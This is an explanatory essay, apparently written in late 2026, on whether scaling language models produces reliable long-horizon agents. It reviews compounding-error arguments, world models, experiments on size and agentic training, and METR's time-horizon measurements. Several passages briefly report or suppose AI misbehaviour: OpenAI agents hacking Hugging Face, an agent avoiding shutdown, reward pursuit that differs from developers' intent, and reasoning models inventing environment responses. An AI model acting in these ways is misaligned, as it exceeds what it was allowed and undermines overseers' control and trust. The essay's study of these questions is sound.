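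One error can also make later errors more likely. In Miranda's model, that would happen if a mistake left the system less able to recover. If its chance of getting back on track fell from 10% to 1%, it would be on track only half the time. Sinha and colleagues found this kind of effect in models that answered directly, and it persisted when they prompted such models to reason step by step first. They didn't find it in models trained with RL to reason before answering.

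The error rate may also rise as the job goes on, perhaps because the model has more text to keep track of. If the rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points every hundred steps, the horizon at 50% success is about 285 steps, compared with 693 if it stayed constant.

What counts as an error also matters. At a 1% error rate per token, a model would have an even chance of producing 69 correct tokens in a row, or perhaps fifty words. Models were already writing coherent pages in 2024, so either their error rate was far lower or most departures from the expected text did no harm. The forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* includes the second explanation, that text can drift away from anything in the training data and still be coherent and true.

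In the podcast interview, Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether training might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people usually ask, perhaps 80% of them. But he said the set of possible prompts is so vast that training covers only a tiny part of it, and a strange enough prompt will produce nonsense. This is a serious objection, but the compounding formula adds little to it, because it concerns how well models handle unfamiliar situations and would apply even to a one-step task.

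### World models

LeCun argues that AI needs a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined one as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. An agent with a good world model can simulate sequences of actions and choose the one that best meets its objective. LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

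LeCun's usual example of planning is a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get a taxi, and eventually how to stand up from the chair. Nobody could plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, partly because they can't know the traffic in advance. In the interview, he accepted that a language model could produce the upper levels of such a plan if it had trained on similar ones. He doubted that it could produce the lowest levels or plan for new situations, and said nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels for itself.

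LeCun thinks text can't supply this knowledge because people rarely write down what everyone learns as a baby. In the 2024 slides, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. In a later interview in *AI for the Real World*, Gamble reports a lower estimate of the data carried by the optic nerve, which makes the two amounts roughly equal. The case for learning from video now depends on what kind of information it contains rather than how much.

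Learning a world model from video is hard too. If someone balances a pen on its tip and lets go, anyone can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on such unpredictable details. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the scene that leaves them out.

But a world model can also make mistakes. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a plan of 69 steps has an even chance of containing an error. The natural solution is to act, see what happens and plan again. A language-model agent that runs its code and reads the result already does something similar. Prediction seems most valuable where the agent can't safely experiment, as with a chemical plant or a patient's treatment, which are among the uses LeCun has in mind.

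LeCun has changed his mind about some abilities. His 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, maths and tool use among the things language models were not good for. In Gamble's interview he says that they work well for coding and maths, where manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning, but will "never" manage everyday planning. In July he still argued that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

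He rejects relying on pretraining scale, and adding more agentic training to a language model wouldn't satisfy him either, because in the 2024 slides he also recommends abandoning RL in most cases and planning with a world model instead. But he hasn't argued that scale is unimportant for every design. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes him as saying that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs".

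LeCun doubts AI systems' abilities, but he doesn't fear that they will pursue goals nobody assigned them. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed badly designed test environments. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do".

### Learning from experience

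In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton argue that a system trained on human data will struggle to go far beyond what people already know, and that the next gains will come from agents learning from the results of their own actions. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* describes how they divide the field's history into an era of simulation, with AlphaGo, an era of human data, with GPT-3, and an era of experience, beginning in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks them.

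Today's models mostly learn from short episodes, but Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from a continuing stream of experience, so that an action can bring benefits months later. They also want rewards to come from the world instead of from a person judging whether an action looks sensible. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

Sutton and Silver want to put enormous amounts of computation into learning, so their argument isn't against scale. They deny only that pretraining on human data is enough. A supporter of the scaling hypothesis who counts reinforcement learning as scaling could agree with most of their paper.

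The hard part is getting the experience. A proof checker can judge millions of attempts quickly, but an agent that advises on business strategy might wait a year for one result, which many other things will also have affected. More computing power doesn't shorten that wait. Developers can build simulations, but an agent trained in a simulation also learns from its errors.

Silver seems to have since moved further from language models. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that he had left to found a new lab, Ineffable Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the lab's investors, describes a system with "No pre-training. No imitation." AlphaProof, by contrast, began with human proofs. If the new system works, it will show that experience can replace human data, a stronger claim than that experience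 should supplement it.

### Learning on the job

Patel thinks continual learning is the main thing missing. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that human employees are valuable mainly because they pick up context, notice their own failures and improve over months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can use what is in its input, including notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it.

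Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody learns to play well that way, however good the instructions are. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032.

Under the compounding formula, an agent that makes fewer errors with practice could complete much longer jobs. Suppose its error rate starts at 1% and each step of practice reduces that rate by a fiftieth. The agent then has about a 61% chance of never making a mistake, however long the job is. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the chance of having made no mistakes would fall below 61% after 50 steps.

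Notes and longer inputs can partly serve the same purpose. An agent moving a billing system to a new database can record which tests are unreliable and read its notes the next morning. That may be enough for a week-long job, but it is less clear that it would be enough for a year-long one, where much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down.

Patel doubts that scaling today's training methods will produce this ability, although he expects researchers to find some way of getting it. In December 2025 he pointed out that developers were paying for RL environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He asked why anyone would need to build in those skills beforehand if models were about to learn on the job as people do. One answer is that building them in is profitable in the meantime. Another is that enough varied practice might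 teach a model how to learn, which is roughly what a supporter of scaling would predict.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped start the era of large models, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, only with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another and then, when the user complains, brings back the first. He compared such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but may have a worse career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

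Sutskever later clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. That puts him between the camps. He could be right even if agents continue to handle longer and longer tasks, because his standard is a system that learns as efficiently as a person, and an agent might finish a month of programming without meeting it.

### One model or several

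Liao and colleagues, who favour systems of specialised agents, argue that if two tasks have different optimal parameter settings, a single model has to compromise and will do worse at each than a specialist. They call this the "average trap".

They then compare how much data each approach needs. In their analysis, a single learner's error falls as *N*^(−1/*D*), where *N* is the amount of data and *D* is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. Halving the error therefore takes 2^*D* times as much data, or about a million times as much for 20 dimensions. If a router can send each input to a specialist that deals with only 5 dimensions, halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

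These figures depend on the generous assumptions that the router makes almost no mistakes, the tasks divide cleanly, and the single model doesn't exploit any structure in the problem. Real language models do exploit structure, and a large one can respond to a poem and a tax return in quite different ways without averaging the two. Many multi-agent systems also run copies of the same general model, so their success is at least partly evidence for scaling that model. The paper gives a reason to divide up work, but it doesn't show that scaling a single model must fail.

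### Why code and maths came first

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that useful agents would take a decade, not a year, because existing agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use computers well and had other gaps. He considered these problems solvable but didn't expect larger models to solve them automatically.

By 2026 Karpathy was relying on agents himself. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes him as feeling that he is becoming the bottleneck, because he has to work out what to build and how to direct his agents. Dubach also reports that models that excel at code still give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though walking would leave the car at home. Karpathy seems to have become more impressed with what agents can do in programming without deciding that they are reliable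 in general.

Dubach attributes the pattern to RL needing results that a program can check, which code and maths provide. LeCun attributes it to code and maths consisting mostly of symbols. If Dubach is right, developers should be able to extend long unaided work to physical tasks once they have good enough simulations and measurements, while legal strategy may stay difficult even though it consists almost entirely of words. If LeCun is right, language models should continue to struggle with physical tasks even when a computer can score every attempt.

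## Experiments on model size and autonomous behaviour

Successive generations of AI differ in much more than size, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of size usually compare models of different sizes from one open family, whose parameters anyone can download. They most often use Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The leading American developers rarely disclose how large their best models are, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

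An agent on a long task has to plan what to do and then carry out the plan without making mistakes. A larger model could be much better at carrying out plans without being any better at making them, so the most useful experiments test the two abilities separately.

### Following a plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a test of execution alone. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, a model that receives "apple" and then "chair" should answer 12 and then 7. Because the model is given the plan (which word to look up next) and the knowledge (each word's number), it only has to keep the total correct.

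Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. Every model had all the knowledge it needed, so the common explanation that larger models do better because they know more doesn't account for this difference.

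Even so, the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best-performing model, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance after 15 turns. Since the model's accuracy was near-perfect on the first turn, it must have dropped on later ones.

To separate the effect of a longer input from that of earlier mistakes, Sinha's group rewrote the record of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Errors in the record lowered accuracy, even for models of that size. Greater size therefore helped with the long input but didn't remove the tendency to repeat past errors.

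This may be a side effect of pretraining. A model trained to continue text will tend to follow a page of wrong sums with another wrong sum, and a larger model may be better at picking up the pattern.

Qwen3's reasoning models didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. It isn't clear why. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, but the setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Deleting older turns from the input also helped models that don't reason. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, because the checking took up a lot of the input and introduced new mistakes.

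In another version of the test, the model received many words at once and had to give the correct total at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add even four numbers without reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100, a difference that size can't explain. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the compounding-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step.

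This is not a realistic way to use a language model, since an agent with tools could write a short program to do the sum. The scoring also counts a run as failed after one mistake, even if the model could have corrected it. But the underlying problem also occurs outside arithmetic. Sinha's group examined failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures involved a model building on its own earlier mistakes. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in a realistic task was a mistake.

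### Choosing what to investigate

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "executional intelligence", which is doing an assigned task well, from "investigatory intelligence", which is deciding what is worth looking into. Most tests of agents start with a question, but the paper's benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives an agent a database, tools for querying it, and an instruction to, for example, start analysing a particular user. The agent chooses its own questions and decides when to stop.

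Liu's group tested AI agents on three databases, covering hospital patients, people wearing activity trackers, and the accounts of American companies. Each database came with material that the agent couldn't see, such as doctors' notes or survey answers. The group used this material to compile 2,058 facts that an analyst could infer from the data, and more than fifty experts screened them. The group then used GPT-5 mini to judge how many of these facts the agent's findings supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 47.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 37.1%.

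In the Qwen2.5 family, ten times as many parameters improved accuracy by less than 3%, and some smaller models beat larger ones. Versions that accept longer inputs weren't consistently better either. Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, whose developers put more emphasis on reasoning and agentic training, explored the hospital and company databases for more rounds, although they use only 3 or 4 billion parameters at a time.

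Liu and colleagues conclude that agentic training matters more than scale. Their evidence that size did little for Qwen2.5 is fairly direct, but their evidence for agentic training is weaker because a new model generation changes many things at once. Qwen3-Next also uses few of its parameters for any one token but has 80 billion in total, so it isn't small in every sense.

They also compared self-directed with assigned exploration. For the assigned version, they turned each fact on the checklist into an explicit question and gave these questions to Qwen3-Next with the same databases. In the self-directed version, they scored both the findings the model wrote down after each round and its final report.

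| Database | Self-directed: findings from each round | Self-directed: final report | Assigned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 16.8% | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| Company accounts | 45.6% | 31.1% | 70.6% |
| Activity trackers | 35.4% | 32.9% | 32.0% |
| Average | 32.6% | 28.3% | 43.2% |

In the company accounts, the model could find many of the facts it had missed on its own when it was given a question. With the activity trackers, a question didn't help at all. There the model had to infer people's mental states from signals such as walking and sleep, and the inference was presumably the hard part.

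The comparison somewhat overstates how much worse models do when they direct themselves. An assigned question indicates what the examiner is looking for, while an agent working on its own might find something equally valuable that isn't on the checklist. To check for this, Liu's group had GPT-5 mini compare the models' other findings, and the models that did well on the checklist also tended to have more useful findings outside it. That supports the ranking of models but doesn't show how much of the gap in the table comes from the checklist. The result also comes from a single model.

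More computation at answering time doesn't clearly help either. With a larger reasoning budget, Qwen3-Next ran about 12 rounds of queries on the company accounts instead of 28. The scores for its final reports rose from 31.1% to 37.3%, but those for its round-by-round findings fell from 45.6% to 36.4%.

A person chose the task in all of these tests, so even a perfect score on DDR-Bench wouldn't be evidence that a model has goals nobody assigned it.

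Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to testing how models choose an aim. He gave six leading models from 2025 a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them in a prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in every run, and in one run o3 devised an algorithm inspired by ant colonies, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. The other models varied between runs, and some ran experiments on themselves, such as trying to predict their next action.

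These models can evidently produce an aim when asked for one. But the prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose something to explore, so the models were following instructions when they adopted an aim. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and design. He ran the models with little or no randomness in their output, which may explain some of the consistency. The experiment didn't compare models of different sizes, so it can't show whether larger models are more inclined to adopt aims.

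### Size and agentic training

Larger models seem to perform much better than smaller ones when all receive agentic training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, built AgentFounder, a family of models for researching questions on the web. They added a training stage between pretraining and post-training, with about 300 billion tokens of text about planning, searching and using tools. Average accuracy on a set of research benchmarks was 20.4% with 1 billion parameters, 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion.

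One of their training questions, for example, is about an aerospace fair named after a city, which is identified only by a museum with a pyramid in front and by some recent events there. The agent has to work out that this is the 2025 Paris Air Show, and then find the buyer whose firm orders equalled its options, which was Riyadh Air. It is difficult to work out how to reach the answer, but someone else has set the agent's goal.

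Performance in the same experiments also depended heavily on training. AgentFounder's 30-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3.1, which averaged 43.0%, and Kimi K2, which averaged 29.6% despite having about a trillion parameters. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard web-search questions, an ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.5% and one with 235 billion scored 2.3%. AgentFounder, built on the 30-billion base model, scored 39.9%. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the same three models scored 35.9%, 45.6% and 72.8%, so the extra parameters helped more than on BrowseComp, but still less than the training.

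The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. If the 4-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters, as models of that size normally do, the larger model did better because it has more parameters in total, not because it does more computation per token. "Size" can refer to total parameters or to computation per token, and studies don't always separate the two.

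Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *LIMI*, that agency comes from a few well-chosen examples rather than large amounts of data. They fine-tuned a model on 78 examples of software and research projects, and it scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. The same model scored 47.8% when fine-tuned instead on 10,000 examples from another dataset.

"LIMI: Less Is More for Agency" used 78 examples to fine-tune GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters that already scored 45.1% on AgencyBench. It also tested the same examples on the smaller GLM-4.5-Air.

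| Model | Parameters | Before the 78 examples | After the 78 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 billion | 17.0% | 34.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 45.1% | 73.5% |

The larger model did better without the examples than the smaller one did with them, and the examples also raised its score by more points. Su and colleagues mention that GLM-4.5's developers had already trained it on synthetic agent runs, so the 78 examples probably drew out and organised abilities it had gained from extensive earlier training.

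Each of these few examples was also very detailed. Four PhD students worked through each project with GPT-5 and kept trying until it succeeded. The resulting records averaged 42,400 tokens each and totalled about 3.3 million. AgentFounder's dataset was far larger, at 300 billion tokens, but Su's group had a different purpose, which was to give a base model general habits of planning and search. Their results kept improving as they added data. The average rate of success within three attempts rose from 54.2% without the extra training to 62.2% with 315 billion tokens, and nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion.

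LIMI's gain may also not extend far beyond AgencyBench. Xiao and colleagues collected the examples in the same command-line software as they used for the test. They illustrate the projects with a request to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is much the same. On seven other tests with the same software, the simple average of the published scores rises only from 42.1% to 45.6%. The examples clearly helped with projects of that kind, but ten tasks are too few to establish a general law about how agency develops.

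### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model may be able to do every part of a job and still not do the job properly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has given it:

GD = (A − R) / (F − R)

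Here A is the model's average result, R is the average result of choosing actions at random, and F is the best average result an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has a few blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. A single measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by about 0.25 cm. A model that cares about the result, in the everyday sense, should measure each block several times.

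To estimate how well the model could do given its measuring ability, Everitt's group first gave it the simpler task of estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size on every block and builds a tower from the two that seem tallest. Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm tall. Choosing two at random gives an average tower of 16 cm. If the simulated agent averages 17.8 cm and the real model averages 17.2 cm, they beat random choice by 1.8 cm and 1.2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly could still score 1 if it did as well as its poor measurements allow.

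They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning and building. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them.

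The most goal-directed models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Ability predicted the ranking poorly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were almost perfect at building an arrangement from a description, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement. The ranking was fairly consistent across tasks and roughly matched the results of a persistence test, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. The Gemini models were an exception on that test. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

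This is useful evidence that a model's persistence doesn't always match its ability, but it doesn't test the effect of size, since the developers haven't disclosed how large these models are. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be following that training. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect aims the model has from other sources.

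Agents can also fail to use what they have learned from earlier work. Many systems save both full records of past attempts and short summaries of the lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with both to test whether agents depended on them. Scrambling the full records or swapping in irrelevant ones usually made results much worse. Similar changes to the summaries made little difference, even when they were replaced with meaningless symbols.

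The researchers repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models succeeded more often but ignored the summaries just as much, even though each model wrote its own and the larger models should have had better ones. Part of the reason is that many summaries are too vague to help, and the models can answer some questions without them. The result is discouraging for those who hope that written notes can replace learning on the job, although full records did help.

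### Systematic and incoherent errors

Instrumental convergence concerns systems that pursue a goal consistently, even a wrong one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the mistakes of more capable models look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or are closer to random errors.

They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts, using a standard decomposition from statistics:

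error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, its error is all bias, whereas if it picks a different option each time, most of its error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large one has 1 for each. The large model has a fifth as much error, but its incoherence is 50%, up from the small model's 20%.

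The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele's group also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.

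The effect of size was less consistent. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

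Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. The first prediction follows fairly naturally from their results, but the second needs more evidence than they collected. Bias in a multiple-choice test is usually a misconception. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, for example, is consistently wrong without pursuing a goal. Variance can also hide a goal. If an agent tried to avoid being switched off in one run out of 30, the decomposition would count that mostly as variance, but the agent's developers would still want to know about it.

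The paper also acknowledges that its tasks had clear right answers, which gave the models little reason to learn the wrong objective. If developers reward something slightly different from what they want, a more capable model may pursue the reward more accurately, and the remaining error will be systematic. The experiments mostly leave out this case, which is the one people have in mind when they worry about models pursuing goals nobody assigned.

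Incoherence is also partly fixable. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, and larger reasoning budgets reduced incoherence slightly for most models. An agent can't average several attempts at an action it can take only once, such as sending an email, but it can often write several drafts and check them before sending one.

### Why scale affects these behaviours differently

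Larger Qwen models were much better at keeping a running total but hardly better at exploring a database. This makes sense if size mainly improves the accuracy of each step. In the adding task, the next step is always obvious, so a long run requires only accuracy. In a database, the agent has to notice that there is more to find, so a larger model that writes better queries gains little if it stops as early as a smaller one. Liu's group examined 206 missed facts and attributed 58% of them to exploration that was too narrow or too shallow, often because the agent had stopped early.

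AgentFounder's results fit this explanation. Its training taught models to keep searching, and among models trained this way, size made a large difference. Training on LIMI's 78 examples also helped the larger model more. So size and agentic training may strengthen each other, with training making the model continue and size making each step more likely to succeed.

However, AgentFounder answered assigned questions, while the Qwen2.5 models that gained so little from size were exploring on their own. Their small gains could be due to either the lack of agentic training or the lack of an assigned question. Running AgentFounder's three sizes on a task like DDR-Bench would help show which. If the largest did far better there too, choosing what to investigate would look like another skill that improves with scale, given the right training.

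Persistence seems to depend more on what developers reward than on model size. Everitt's group found that some models could measure accurately but did not do so, and that changing the prompt altered the results somewhat. Persistence also differs from choosing a goal, since the models in these tests already had one.

These experiments mostly support the broad definition of scaling. Adding parameters alone improves execution but leaves gaps in exploration and in the use of past experience. Adding agentic training and reasoning closes some of those gaps. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether scale gives systems goals of their own, because almost all the researchers assigned the goal, and Szeider, who didn't, told the models to find one.

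### How far the results apply to the strongest models

The absolute scores are already a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. A limit of 15 turns for a model that answers without reasoning is weak evidence about agents that reason, write programs and check their work. GPT-5 had far exceeded that limit by 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since recorded a steep rise in the length of software tasks that agents complete. DDR-Bench's best score, 47.7%, also comes from a model from September 2025.

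The trends with size are more durable, but most come from a narrow range of models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An ability that stays flat over a tenfold increase in size may still improve over the next hundredfold, particularly if the smaller models are all too weak to use it. Leading developers also increase size, reasoning and agentic training together, so a flat trend for size alone wouldn't limit their models much.

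Zhao's result is the most likely to apply to current models, because the group repeated parts of the experiment on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that they also neglected summaries. Everitt's result is less likely to apply. Current agents routinely reason, and developers train them on long tasks where stopping early means failure, so they would probably score higher. Everitt's group also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the responses that the test environment was supposed to give, which made systematic testing difficult.

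Hägele's finding about length could matter more now that agents work for many hours, since variance has more time to build up. But it describes what kind of errors remain, not how many. An agent that completes nearly all of its day-long tasks could be reliable enough for many companies to leave it unsupervised overnight, even if its failures are highly incoherent.

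## How long AI agents work unaided, in tests and in use

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how long a task an AI agent can complete without help. Engineers and businesspeople keep reposting the graph of these horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, according to *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay on the AI news site Transformer. The graph comes from tests that METR designed. Some AI companies have also published records of how agents perform on real work, where the tasks they complete reliably are much shorter.

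### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to write special code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs about 30 times faster.

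The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. They have about five years' experience on average, and most earn bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would (one hour and four hours give two hours). METR's researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks.
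2. An agent attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people. A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. METR reads off the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The curve in step 3 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

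The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. These two numbers imply that β is close to 1. The model would then succeed at about 11% of eight-hour tasks, and a user who wanted 99% success could give it only tasks of up to about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

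METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. People often mistake the time horizon for how long an agent can keep running. The steps of a long task must also depend on each other. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas each step in debugging a complicated system depends on what the agent has already tried.

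A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the compounding-error argument. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, tasks of the same length would have similar success rates. Some tasks are evidently much harder for an agent than their length suggests. This helps explain why 80% horizons are so much shorter, since an agent reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that it can do nearly all of them.

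### From one hour to 27

Kwa's group tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. Horizons seemed to grow faster among models released in 2024, but there were too few of them to be sure.

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the acceleration and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

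| When METR published | Model | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

Had the seven-month trend continued from March 2025, the horizon in November 2026 would have been about seven hours.

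These numbers don't all come from the same test, because METR kept running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the best models were near the limit of what that set could measure too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate literally, since the test has few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long those take people. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the November report used new, harder tasks.

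METR treats each task's human completion time as exactly known, although it may come from two or three people. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be about five hours or 28.

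The trend is understandably steadier than the individual horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would distort that rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

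*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found a different problem. Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for an AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and early 2024 had horizons in the easy range, so some of the growth in horizons around then probably overstates how much models improved. But this can't explain the acceleration since 2025, because the leading models had left that range by then.

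### Tasks with clear answers

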